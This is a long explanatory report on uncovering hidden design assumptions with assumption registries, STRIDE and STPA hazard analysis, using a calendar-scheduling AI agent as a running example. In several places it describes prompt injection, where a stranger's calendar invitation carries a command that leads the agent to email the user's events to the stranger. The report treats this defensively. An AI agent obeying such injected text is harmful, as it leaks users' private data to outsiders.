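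*A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) describes a simpler template by the security specialist Adam Shostack. Besides the assumption, it has fields for "Impact if wrong", "Who to talk to" and "Who's following up". Shostack also recommends putting the checks into the team's issue tracker, so that developers treat a doubtful assumption like a bug.

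The following entry combines Shostack's fields with those of Dewar and Leveson. It covers the calendar agent's assumption about people who send invitations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Everyone who can add text to the calendar wants only to arrange a meeting. |
| What relies on it | The agent reads event descriptions in full and can email any address. |
| Load-bearing? | Yes. If it is false, the agent needs different permissions. |
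| Vulnerable? | Yes. Anyone who knows the user's address can send an invitation. |
| Impact if wrong | The agent obeys a command in an invitation and emails the week's events to a stranger. |
| Who to talk to | The administrator of the firm's calendar system |
| Who's following up | A named engineer on the agent team |
| How to check | Count the events that outsiders created and read a sample of their descriptions. |
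| When to check | Before release, then monthly |
| Leading indicator | Outsiders create a growing share of events, or a description contains text addressed to an AI system. |
| Signpost | The firm gives the agent another tool or more data, such as contracts. |
| Shaping action | Let the email tool write only to attendees of the event that the agent has just changed. |
| Hedging action | Prepare a switch that disables the email tool, and a procedure for warning people whose data has leaked. |

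The shaping action leaves a gap, because a stranger who sends an invitation is normally on the attendee list as the event's organiser. If the agent reschedules that event, the restricted tool will still accept the stranger's address. The safeguard therefore relies on a new assumption, that everyone on an attendee list is allowed to read whatever the agent writes.

In Dewar's account, planning itself creates assumptions like this one. Leveson gives a similar case from TCAS, whose designers let pilots switch off its climb and descend instructions so that these wouldn't distract them during take-off. The designers then had to assume that pilots would use the switch only at such moments. A registry can help uncover such assumptions because an entry puts the threat and the safeguard side by side, but a reader still has to check one against the other.

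### Documents that force assumptions into writing

Designers write down some assumptions even without a registry, because another document requires them. Developers of automated vehicles, for instance, write an operational design domain, which lists the conditions the vehicle is designed for, such as road types, speeds, weather and times of day. The equivalent for the calendar agent might be "calendars of employees, each with a single owner". Whoever writes "a single owner" has to notice that some calendars are shared.

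Broad descriptions can hide assumptions. "City streets at night" includes people crossing in the middle of a block without mentioning them. Harel and colleagues give the example of a specification that describes road lanes but not their width, and so implies that the vehicle can behave the same way in lanes of any width.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Whoever writes it breaks the main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. When a step works only with some further fact about the environment, the writer has to support that fact or list it as an assumption. This is the same test as Jackson's attempt to deduce the requirement from the specification and the domain knowledge. The test depends on somebody trying hard to break the argument. For example, a sympathetic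 reviewer may accept "The user approves every change, so the agent sends no unwanted email" without asking whether the user knew about the email.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of a system's intended purpose and of its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers therefore have to write down what the system is for and consider who might use it differently.

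These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety rules cover. The European standards bodies have twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that would explain how to comply, and had published only one by October 2026.

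An ordinary calendar agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the duty would not apply to its developer. Even where the duty applies, a provider can only record misuse that someone on the team has foreseen. But the word "reasonably" adds an outside standard, since a regulator can ask what a careful provider would have foreseen, even if this one did not.

### What 96 analysts wrote down

Van Landuyt and Joosen's study is one of the closest looks at the assumptions analysts record when asked to. It concerned STRIDE, a method for finding security threats. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts diagram how data moves through a system, then ask which kinds of threat apply to each part.

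The participants were 91 master's students and five experts. They analysed part of a real commercial service that produces invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, online banking or post. They worked on paper for two and a half hours, considered only the first four kinds of threat, and listed their assumptions on a separate sheet. The students produced 602 assumptions and the experts 38, or about seven per person. Van Landuyt and Joosen then classified each one by its role in the analysis:

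| | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes a threat | 58% | 74% |
| Explains why a threat applies | 24% | 18% |
| Affects a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| States a condition but not its role | 70% | 58% |

The last row overlaps with the other three, because the researchers could usually work out a role that the participant hadn't stated.

Most of the assumptions gave participants a reason to stop looking for threats. One participant wrote that encryption keys are stored safely, which ruled out several threats. If that proved false, someone would need to reconsider all of those threats, but most entries didn't identify the threats they affected. The researchers reconstructed the role of 98% of the assumptions by comparing them with the rest of each analysis. A maintenance engineer might not have the time or the documents to do the same.

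Only about 9% of the assumptions referred to an attacker, even indirectly, which is surprising for a method that focuses on attacks. The participants wrote far more about protections they assumed were in place, such as encrypted passwords. Someone who writes "passwords are encrypted" may also be assuming, without recording it, that no attacker can get the password another way.

The number of assumptions in an analysis had no discernible relation to the number of threats (p = 0.21). If listing assumptions did prompt participants to think of more threats, the effect could have been masked, because they used most assumptions to exclude threats. The result therefore neither supports nor refutes the idea that listing assumptions helps people find more threats.

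One finding supports writing assumptions down. On a conservative reading, the researchers judged 39 of the students' assumptions implausible, and 23 of the 91 students had made at least one of these. For example, one student assumed that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although they reveal who has received and read a document. A knowledgeable reader could reject these assumptions by reading the list.

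The study's general findings are more likely to apply beyond students than its percentages are. The students all started with the same diagram and time limit, so the study shows well how varied written assumptions are and how easily people leave out the purpose of an assumption. They also knew the system from a long project, and 98% said that they knew it well enough for the task. However, the time limit may have encouraged participants to exclude threats, and 85% of the students found it difficult to specify assumptions. The five experts excluded threats even more often than the students did, but they were too few to establish a difference. A sister study of privacy threats, in which 122 students recorded 845 assumptions about a smart-meter system, had broadly similar results, but it doesn't show whether those results apply beyond students.

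A larger limitation concerns the question of discovery. The researchers counted what people wrote, and had no independent list of the assumptions that the participants relied on without writing them down. The 640 entries therefore can't show what share of the important assumptions reached the page. (How many threats STRIDE analysts overlook is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

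### What practitioners count as an assumption

Professionals do not agree on what belongs in an assumption registry. Mothilal and colleagues asked 22 interviewees to define "assumption" and to analyse passages from the documentation of three large language models. Some interviewees saw assumptions as things a project must take for granted before it can start. A machine-learning developer gave the example of believing that numbers can model human behaviour, since without that belief there would be no work to do. Others saw assumptions in particular decisions about data, models or business goals, such as treating an empty field in a dataset as having no meaning.

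Givens of the first sort are unlikely to get a check and an owner. In the interviews, they tended to become requirements or items in a limitations section, and they got little examination after that. For an agent, "the user is an employee of the firm" could easily become a requirement, and people would then stop treating it as something that might be false.

Decisions about data and models got more scrutiny, but often only after a surprise. A technical lead said his team took certain things for granted until a model performed better than expected, and only then looked for a flaw in the data. This approach will miss an assumption that improves a system's apparent performance too little to raise suspicion.

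A few interviewees had used an "assumptions tracker". One said it held a simple description of each assumption and the name of someone responsible, but rarely the reason for the assumption. The students left out much the same information. Teams also seldom updated their records after acting on an assumption. Another technical lead, who tried to reduce each assumption to one clear statement, admitted that he would later "forget what I had in mind when I was writing those things down".

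Mothilal and colleagues suggest recording each assumption with the goal it serves and noting whether it concerns the meaning of the goal, the choice of action, or the expectation that the action will achieve the goal. For the calendar agent, the goal might be that the user stays in control, and the action is to ask for approval. The three assumptions would then be that control means approving each change, that asking is better than showing a preview, and that people read the question before they click "yes". Working through all three categories could well lead a developer to the last assumption, which matters most here. The proposal includes a worked example but no trial of whether it helps people find more assumptions.

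The interviewees were volunteers from online communities, chosen for their experience, and most worked in richer countries. The interviews are good evidence that the confusion exists, but they can't show how common trackers are or how well the best ones work. They were also about machine learning in general, and teams that build agents may have different habits.

### Searching project text automatically

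Software teams leave many assumptions in code comments, bug reports and discussions, where a program could look for them. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, compared several classifiers on text from TensorFlow and Keras, two frameworks for building neural networks. They labelled 15,354 sentences, of which a third stated assumptions, a third expressed possible assumptions (such as guesses and expectations) and a third did neither.

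The best classifier was ALBERT, a small language model trained for the task, with an F1 score of 0.958. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are relevant with the share of relevant sentences found, and a perfect score is 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, came second with 0.886. Today's models would probably do better.

The score is less impressive than it seems because a sentence had to contain a word such as "assume" or "assumption" to count as a stated assumption, so an ordinary text search could find all the candidates. The equal thirds also make the task easier than it would be in practice, since only about 5,000 of the more than one million sentences in the two projects state an assumption. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of the rest would produce around 20,000 false alarms.

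Yang, Liang and Ma explicitly exclude hidden assumptions, which a reader would have to infer from context. Some of the stated assumptions were already known to be false when someone wrote about them. For example, one report describes an image function that "incorrectly assumes" data of a certain shape and flips pictures along the wrong axis.

Harel and colleagues propose a more ambitious search. They would automatically compare a project's documents, code, tests and manuals with outside knowledge such as textbooks, regulations, accounts of famous failures and the documentation of competing products, and question anything that appears in only one of the two. For example, if manuals for other calendar software discuss assistants who manage a superior's calendar, but the agent's documents never mention them, its designers may have assumed that such people don't exist.

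Questions from a language model could uncover an assumption that left no trace in the project's own text. Harel and colleagues tried parts of this idea with ChatGPT in 2023, in experiments they call "rudimentary". The trials illustrate that a model can raise relevant questions, but they don't establish how often it finds an assumption that matters or how many pointless questions engineers would have to read. Language models have improved greatly since then, which strengthens the case for the idea, but those two things still need to be measured.

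### Can a list contain more than someone noticed?

One objection to registries is that somebody has to think of an assumption before writing it down. Leveson comes close to accepting this when she defends the effort her approach requires. She argues that developers already consider most of the relevant assumptions, so the only new work is to document and use them. On that account, a registry mainly records known assumptions and would do little to uncover ones that nobody held, such as the braking system's dependence on which direction pedestrians crossed.

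Defenders of registries can reply that a good one comes with prompts that direct people to places they would not otherwise look. The best measurement in their favour comes from a drinking-water treatment plant, where Dokas and colleagues derived warning signs using an extension of STPA, the hazard analysis method explained in the next section. Leveson reports that they identified 43 signs, six of which the staff were already using. The plant's managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to its safety system.

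That is a large gain over an informal list, but the 37 new signs are not 37 newly discovered assumptions, since the operators may have known that a tank could overflow without having chosen a signal to watch for it. The study also covered only one plant, and its prompts came from a full hazard analysis rather than a blank form with an "assumptions" column. Prompts also may not elicit what one expects. STRIDE, a method built around attackers, produced few statements about attackers. More specific questions might work better. Harel and colleagues note that when a program checks a condition in one place but not in another, a reviewer can't tell whether the developer expected it always to hold in the second place or forgot to check it. A reviewer can ask about each missing check without anyone having noticed an assumption first.

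Outside readers are the other likely source of discoveries. Dewar recommends showing them the list with the remark "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add any that seem obvious but are missing. He says some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way. The Tempe crash makes this plausible, since Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers.

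A team can also find outside readers by publishing its list. The developers of SecureDrop, a system whistleblowers use to send documents to journalists, publish their threat analysis and the main assumptions under which the system is secure. But outsiders may not read a published list critically. One data scientist told Mothilal and colleagues that he treats the safety reports that accompany language models as "terms and conditions" and goes straight to the technical documents.

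A long, tidy registry may lead even careful readers to focus on the listed assumptions and overlook missing ones. Harel and colleagues observe that an expert examining a diagram can become absorbed in checking what is there and miss what is absent. It is probably wise to have outsiders study the agent and write down the assumptions they find before they see the team's list, although this gives up some of the help that Dewar expects the list to provide.

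Checks on the running system work without anyone having to read anything. The program that Doshi and colleagues place between the model and its tools could, for example, block every email to a person outside the firm. A rule like this tests a stated assumption, but it can also reveal an unstated one. If the rule starts blocking messages to a client who regularly attends meetings, the team learns that it had assumed the calendar would include no clients. Broad rules are better at this than narrow ones because they react to anything outside the expected range, including exceptions nobody named in advance. They also interrupt more legitimate work, and a team under pressure may loosen them, as the operators at Bhopal did with their alarm.

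Such a check can only detect problems in what it measures. For example, a rule about addresses would have let the email about the medical appointment through. The response to an alarm also matters. Ariane 5's guidance units detected the oversized number but responded by shutting down.

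## How does STPA lead an analyst to an unstated assumption?

The drinking-water plant's new warning signs came from an extension of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), whose handbook is Leveson and Thomas (2018). STPA is a hazard analysis, in which people go through a system piece by piece and ask what could go wrong. STPA treats accidents as failures of control.

Older hazard analyses mostly start from a part that breaks, but STPA also covers accidents in which every part works. The handbook gives an example from Washington State's car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them. The device worked as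 designed, but its designers had in effect assumed that any car moving with its engine off was being stolen.

An analyst looks for such cases in four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands and the feedback.
3. For each command, work out the conditions in which it would be unsafe.
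4. Explain how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could fail to have its intended effect.

The calendar agent that disclosed a medical appointment is small enough to take through all four, with "send email" as the command of interest.

### Losses, hazards and the diagram

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of sensitive information. Two are enough for the calendar agent:

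- **L1:** Private information reaches someone the user did not want to tell.
- **L2:** Somebody misses a meeting because its time has changed.

A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when conditions in the environment are at their worst. It has to be something the designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear power plant, whose engineers can't control the wind or the position of the nearest city but can control whether radioactive material gets out. For the agent, the hazards might be:

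- **H1:** The agent has sent details of an event to someone who is not entitled to them (leads to L1).
- **H2:** The calendar shows a new time that an attendee doesn't know about (leads to L2).

Neither has to end badly, since Bob might delete the email about the appointment unread or check the calendar before his meeting. But the analyst has to suppose that he reads the email and doesn't check the calendar. Like Leveson's question about whether an assumption could fail, this rule stops a designer from dismissing a hazard as unlikely.

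The control structure usually takes the form of boxes and arrows, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent | Edit an event; approve or refuse a change | A question about the new time |
| Agent | The calendar | Update event | The list of events with their details |
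| Agent | What attendees know about the meeting | Send email | None |

Each controller also has a process model, which is its estimate of the state of the thing it controls. The process model of an aircraft's automatic brake, for example, has to include whether the aircraft has landed. Engineers specify this process model and choose the sensors that update it. In an agent built on a language model, nobody has written the process model down. It consists of whatever the language model infers from its training and the text it has been given.

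Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a controller's responsibilities, deriving the information it needs to meet them, and then checking whether any feedback provides that information. The automatic brake has to act on landing, so it needs a signal that the aircraft is down, which a switch that senses weight on the wheels can provide. The calendar agent has to notify attendees without revealing anything private, so it needs information about who is attending and what each of them may be told. The list of events shows who is attending but not what they may be told.

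The user also lacks feedback, because nothing shows them the email before they approve the new time.

### When is sending an email unsafe?

In the third step, the analyst goes through four ways a command can lead to a hazard. These are called unsafe control actions.

| Type | "Send email" |
|---|---|
| Missing | The agent does not email an attendee when the meeting has moved. (H2) |
| Given, but unsafe | The agent sends an email that explains the change when the recipient is not entitled to know the reason. (H1) |
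| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent sends the email after an attendee has already set off for the meeting. (H2) |
| Stops too soon or lasts too long | Not applicable, because sending an email is a single act. |

The second row leads to the unstated assumption. Every entry has to include a context, meaning the circumstances that make the command unsafe. "The agent sends an email that explains the change" is incomplete, since giving a reason is normally polite. The analyst has to add when an explanation would do harm, such as "when the recipient is not entitled to know the reason".

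The analyst next checks whether the design prevents the agent from sending such an email in that context, and finds that it doesn't. The design is therefore safe only if the context never arises. This requires an assumption that nobody had stated, that **everyone notified of a changed meeting is allowed to see the reason for the change**.

The same reasoning works for any entry. If a command is unsafe in context C, and nothing in the design prevents the command in C, the design relies on C never occurring. In the notation of requirements engineering, "C never occurs" belongs in K, the list of domain assumptions.

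Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes about it. An analyst who wrote "when the agent wrongly believes that the reason is harmless" would already be explaining the error. It is better to establish first what the environment could contain, and explain the error in the fourth step.

They also advise analysts to double-check any type they marked as not applicable. Doshi and colleagues imagine a calendar agent negotiating new times by email, and a negotiation does have a duration. The agent could stop once the first few people had agreed, which would be safe only if everyone who hadn't replied could also attend.

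Leveson and Thomas say the four types are provably complete. That completeness applies to the rows of the table but not to the contexts, which can be any number. An analyst might write "when the address is wrong" in the second row and move on without considering why it might be wrong. The calendar example makes the discovery look easier than it would be in practice, because we already know about the leak.

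### Why would the agent send it?

The fourth step produces loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command or a hazard comes about. Wrong feedback is a common cause. The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated one of these signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

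Engineers knew that the sensors did this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest it may have been left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. Anyone who left the signals out for that reason was assuming the software would start later, and the programmers made that assumption false without knowing that anyone depended on it.

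Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes according to where in the loop the problem arises. Applied to the email, they could look like this:

- **The feedback is right, but the controller acts badly on it.** The title shows that the appointment is medical, and the model mentions it anyway because people usually give a reason when they move a meeting.
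- **The feedback is wrong or missing.** The title is only "Dr Lee, 12–1", and nothing marks the event as private. The agent takes Dr Lee for a client and names her in the email.
- **A safe command goes astray.** Bob already knows about the treatment, so the user lets the agent mention it to him. But his address forwards to his whole team.
- **The command arrives, but the process responds in an unsafe way.** The email reaches only Bob, whose mail program displays the first line while he is sharing his screen.

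The last two scenarios reveal further assumptions, for example that each address belongs to one reader. An analyst who considered only the agent's reasoning would miss these assumptions.

Thomas also provides fill-in-the-blank sentences. One covers what the controller may assume when some feedback is unavailable, and another covers what it believes before any feedback arrives. For the calendar agent, an analyst might complete the first as "When an event has no privacy mark, the agent may assume that its details can be shared." This is close to the assumption from the third step, but the analyst reaches it by examining the agent's process model instead of the recipient's circumstances.

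Thomas, who developed the newer procedure, reports that in projects spanning eight years it has always found scenarios that earlier analyses had missed, and that its results depend less on who does the analysis. He acknowledges that it has more rules and takes longer to teach.

### From the assumption to a rule

Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by starting from stakeholders' values. They list the people the agent affects directly, such as the user, and indirectly, such as the other attendees. They then ask what each group values and define a loss as a violation of one of those values. For example, a leak is a loss because the user values privacy, and a late update is a loss because attendees value timely communication.

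The handbook suggests a similar starting point. The larger difference is that Doshi and colleagues then go directly from losses to the behaviour that could cause them, and then to requirements, without filling in a table of the four types. This is quicker, but it loses some of the prompts that would make an analyst consider, for instance, an email sent too late.

To protect the user's privacy, they turn the unstated assumption into a requirement that the agent must meet. An email about a changed event must contain only the essential details, which are its time, place, title and description. It must not include private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises this.

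A language model might still misjudge what is private. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn the requirement into a specification that a separate program can enforce:

- All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it.
- Anything derived from private information is at least as private.
- Each email must exclude data that is private to its recipient.
- The user can explicitly confirm how private something is.

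Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so neither its title nor a paraphrase of it may appear in his email. Using a technique called information flow control, the program tracks where the information came from and who is allowed to have it, so it doesn't have to recognise that the appointment is sensitive.

The program blocks some flows, such as private data going into an email, and requires others, such as one notification to each attendee after an update. It allows safe actions without confirmation and prompts the user about ambiguous or high-stakes ones. Developers can choose how strict the rules are. A strict rule could forbid the agent to send any email after it has listed the events, while a looser one could allow emails based on approved templates.

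The specification itself assumes that attendees are entitled to every detail of an event, which would be wrong if the user kept private notes about Bob in the description of their meeting. It also depends on what counts as "derived". The agent proposed three o'clock because a private appointment occupied noon, so on a strict reading the new time is private too, and the program would have to block the notification that another requirement calls for. A developer would need to make an exception or ask the user.

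Doshi and colleagues checked their approach with Alloy, a language for describing a system formally. Its analysis tool searches for sequences of steps that violate a rule. Without the restrictions, the tool quickly found a sequence in which private data leaked into an external email. It found no violations when the restrictions were in place, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

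The search was exhaustive only for sequences up to a limited length, in a simplified model of the tools. The team had not yet built the program that would intercept a real agent's calls. The model contains only what the team put into it. If they had assumed that every privacy label is correct, for example, the search could not have shown what happens when one is wrong.

### Google's quota system

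One outage at Google stemmed from an assumption about feedback from another piece of software. Google gives some of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's use and reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it has. Google engineers describe their analysis of this program in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

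The command "reduce the quota" is unsafe when the service needs more than the new quota provides. The engineers then considered the same four classes of scenario as in Thomas's procedure, and one scenario involving bad feedback stood out. The rightsizer gets its usage figures from the quota service, which calculates them in a complicated way from several data collectors. If a figure were too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and reduce the quota to match it.

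Google had worked hard to make the rightsizer calculate and issue quota changes correctly, but understood the usage data less well. The design relied on those data being correct.

In 2021 they were wrong for a critical service, and the rightsizer calculated a new quota far below what the service was actually using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene if it was a mistake, but it never notified anybody that a reduction was pending. During those weeks the whole system was in a hazardous state, although nothing had visibly failed and there was still time to prevent an outage. Then the reduction took effect, and a significant outage followed.

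In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes what seems to be the same outage, with a 30-day delay. In that account, no engineer was monitoring the signs that the change was coming. The delay was a sensible safeguard, but it introduced a second assumption, that somebody would be watching for those signs.

The analysis led Google's engineers to redesign parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to the rightsizer. It is less clear whether they could have predicted the outage, because the USENIX article doesn't give a date for the analysis, and anyone who already knew about the outage would have found the scenario easy to spot. But the engineers say they have since anticipated similar problems in many other systems.

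The article reports that STPA found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems before any of them caused an outage, and that this took "engineer-weeks of work per analysis". That is a large yield for the effort, but the article promotes the method within the industry, and it doesn't report how many of the scenarios were serious or how many the engineers already knew about.

Holthaus provides some evidence that STPA directs attention to places developers neglect. Teams new to the method often turn out to lack adequate feedback in their systems. After training, developers who had assumed that a neighbouring system would work perfectly began to ask what would happen if it gave them bad or late information. An agent's tools are neighbouring systems in this sense. A calendar tool that returned yesterday's events would mislead the agent much as the usage data misled the rightsizer.

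### When nobody wrote the controller

An analyst can read the rightsizer's code to see how it reaches a decision, but can't read a neural network in the same way. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They divide the task into phases and analyse each separately. Where an analyst would normally reason about causes, they run simulations with disturbances such as wind or sensor noise.

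Their example is a drone that delivers a package in a forest. It has to keep at least 0.25 metres away from obstacles. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the drone had to get past a single tree, and its success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 metres per second | 100% |
| 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| 9 metres per second | 55% |
| 18 metres per second | 40% |

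Even in still air, the drone's success rate fell to 90% when there were three trees instead of one. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the training had not included enough disturbances. They proposed limiting this version of the drone to winds of up to 4.5 metres per second and to obstacles like the one it had trained with. They have since added wind to the training but have not yet published the results.

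Checking for the hazard defined in the first step revealed a problem that the success rate alone would not have shown. Even in still air, where every flight succeeded, the drone came closer to the tree than the limit allowed.

With 20 simulated flights per condition, the percentages are rough, but the drop from 100% to 55% is too large to be due to chance. The learned controller's dependence on calm air shows up in its behaviour, so the approach can expose an assumption that no designer consciously made. However, somebody still had to think of testing the controller in wind. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that people have to define the phases, that the tests may miss rare cases, and that a real drone may fail in ways a simulation cannot reproduce.

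The problem is harder for an agent based on a language model. A tester can increase wind speed step by step, but the kinds of event people put in a calendar don't fall on a scale like that.

### Having a language model do the analysis

Even a small system produces a lot of entries. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, consider one with five components and 20 commands. If each command can be unsafe in all four ways, and each unsafe action has one scenario of each of four types, the analyst has to write

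20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions and 80 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios.

Each command adds 16 scenarios, and can add more if it is unsafe in several contexts. Leveson and Thomas describe an industrial project in which an eight-person team spent about 300 hours in total over three weeks. They say that most of the time in such projects goes into learning how the system works, which any method would require.

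Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the losses, the hazards and the control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes, and had it write 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios. Human reviewers rated 78% of the actions and 98% of the scenarios as both correct and useful. Earlier studies with older models had found that about half of the output or less was correct.

The 98% figure is hard to trust. The hazards came from various examples in the handbook, and some had nothing to do with brakes. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 were directly linked to these unrelated hazards, including one in which a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 as correct and useful. Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out that the model may have seen the handbook's examples in training. Newer models would probably write better entries, but the study doesn't show how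 many important ones the model missed.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), language models carry out every step, including the control structure. A program creates a slot for each combination of controller, command and type, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. With models from five companies, this produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system.

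This is a good way to prevent a model from skipping tedious cases. Tetteh and colleagues call it completeness "by construction", but the analysis is complete only relative to the control structure diagram. If the model leaves a controller out of the diagram, the program creates no slots for it.

They also ran STPA on their own kind of tool and found hazards such as an unlogged model call and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. From these hazards they derived principles for the tool to follow, and tested whether models could recover the principles by analysing the tool's design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 18 of the 21 principles about the content of an analysis and all eight about running the tool safely. A weaker pair of models recovered 12 of the content principles and three of the safety principles.

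More capable models therefore seem to find more, although the score came from matching words in the output. It agreed only modestly with a language model judge (κ = 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Who draws the diagram?

The earlier control structure for the calendar agent has no row for the stranger who sends an invitation. An analyst could work through every command in it correctly, find the leak to Bob, and never consider an invitation that contains instructions for the agent. STPA's main weakness as a way to find hidden assumptions is that the analyst thoroughly examines the interactions in the control structure but can miss assumptions about an actor it leaves out.

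The designers usually draw the diagram because they know the system best. If they didn't think of an actor while building the agent, they are unlikely to include it in the diagram. A list of 320 scenarios can then make the omission harder to notice, as a long registry can.

An analyst who missed an assumption earlier may still find it in STPA's fourth step. When the analysis includes security, Leveson and Thomas have analysts ask how an adversary could inject, fake or tamper with each piece of feedback. If the analyst asks this about the calendar agent's list of events, they should see that anyone can inject text by sending an invitation, and can then add the stranger to the diagram. But a team that considers only accidents may skip the question.

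Another reply is to bring in people who did not design the system. Leveson and Thomas warn that designers can be defensive, and may want to remove an unsafe action from the analysis because they had assumed it was impossible. This objection is valuable to an audit because it states an assumption that the design relies on, which the analyst should write down and check. Outsiders know less about the system but are often more willing to suggest flaws. Leveson and Thomas particularly recommend testers, who are used to questioning whether the requirements are right. In the 300-hour project, a master's student who knew STPA but little about the system led the analysis.

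A wider list of stakeholders can also help an analyst find unstated assumptions. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that fixed system boundaries restrict which risks analysts consider. For a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, they prompted a language model to list stakeholders, including people the chatbot affects only indirectly. It listed 20, among them local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. Analysing these stakeholders yielded 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the researchers merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. One of the 50 was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which they say they wouldn't have anticipated otherwise.

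They then designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards, including a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot. When they analysed this design, they realised that nothing ensured an operator would look at the dashboard regularly. Google's delay involved the same flaw, but here the analysts found it by examining the design. Their remedies included automatic alerts and a named person to check in with the operator every month.

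The wider list is harder to review. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards, so that reviewers can see what is missing, and this list has 50. The language model produced the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, but people still had to decide which ones mattered. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they worry that developers will rely on the model too much.

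For the calendar agent, a broad list would probably include people who send invitations. But it might describe them only as people who value a prompt reply, and the analyst would then still have to consider that one of them could be hostile.

These remedies all require someone who can draw a useful diagram, and Google has found this hard to teach. Holthaus describes a two-day workshop in which seven participants modelled seven different software systems. They had particular trouble with the level of detail. A typical diagram of a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes, so whoever draws it has to combine many components and can leave out an actor. A good diagram can reveal a problem by itself. In one with only four boxes, the team immediately noticed that a controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions.

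Google later offered a three-day workshop on the whole method. About half of those who registered attended. They enjoyed it, but most did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. Google has since been developing a self-paced course with homework, hoping people will start on their own before an expert joins them. A small team building an agent will probably have a harder time than Google finding such an expert.

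Such a team could at least ask someone else to draw a second diagram from the agent's logs. The calendar agent's logs would list every address it has written to, and each event it has read would list its creator. Anyone who appears there but not in the first diagram is an actor the designers left out. This only works for actors who have already turned up, so it suits an agent in a limited trial better than one that has had no real users.

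## How often do hazard analyses find what later goes wrong?

The analysis of the calendar agent started from a known leak. To find out how often hazard analysis succeeds when nobody knows the answer, researchers need some other record of what there was to find. There are three main ways to get one:

- Compare the analysis with incidents. Ideally somebody finishes the analysis first and researchers then wait to see what goes wrong, but serious incidents are rare and the wait may be long.
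- Give analysts a system with a known flaw, hide the answer, and see whether the flaw turns up in their results.
- Have independent teams analyse the same system and compare their lists. This doesn't require an incident, but it can't reveal anything that every team overlooked.

*On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas's 1985 dissertation, evaluated two methods. In work safety analysis, analysts look for hazards in each step of a job. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process section by section and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to imagine departures from the intended operation.

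Suokas had analysts examine the same object separately to see whether they agreed, and compared their results with those of other methods and with accident records. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had obvious gaps. Suokas attributed the gaps partly to the two methods themselves. They suggest where to look but don't specify every step of the search, so the results depend a lot on the analyst.

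### Four methods and 69 incidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, put numbers on such gaps. They collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They then considered HAZOP and three other methods:

- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and works out the consequences.
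- Action error analysis goes through an operator's actions and asks what would happen if the operator omitted one or got it wrong.
- The management oversight and risk tree (MORT) is a branching checklist that covers supervision and management as well as equipment.

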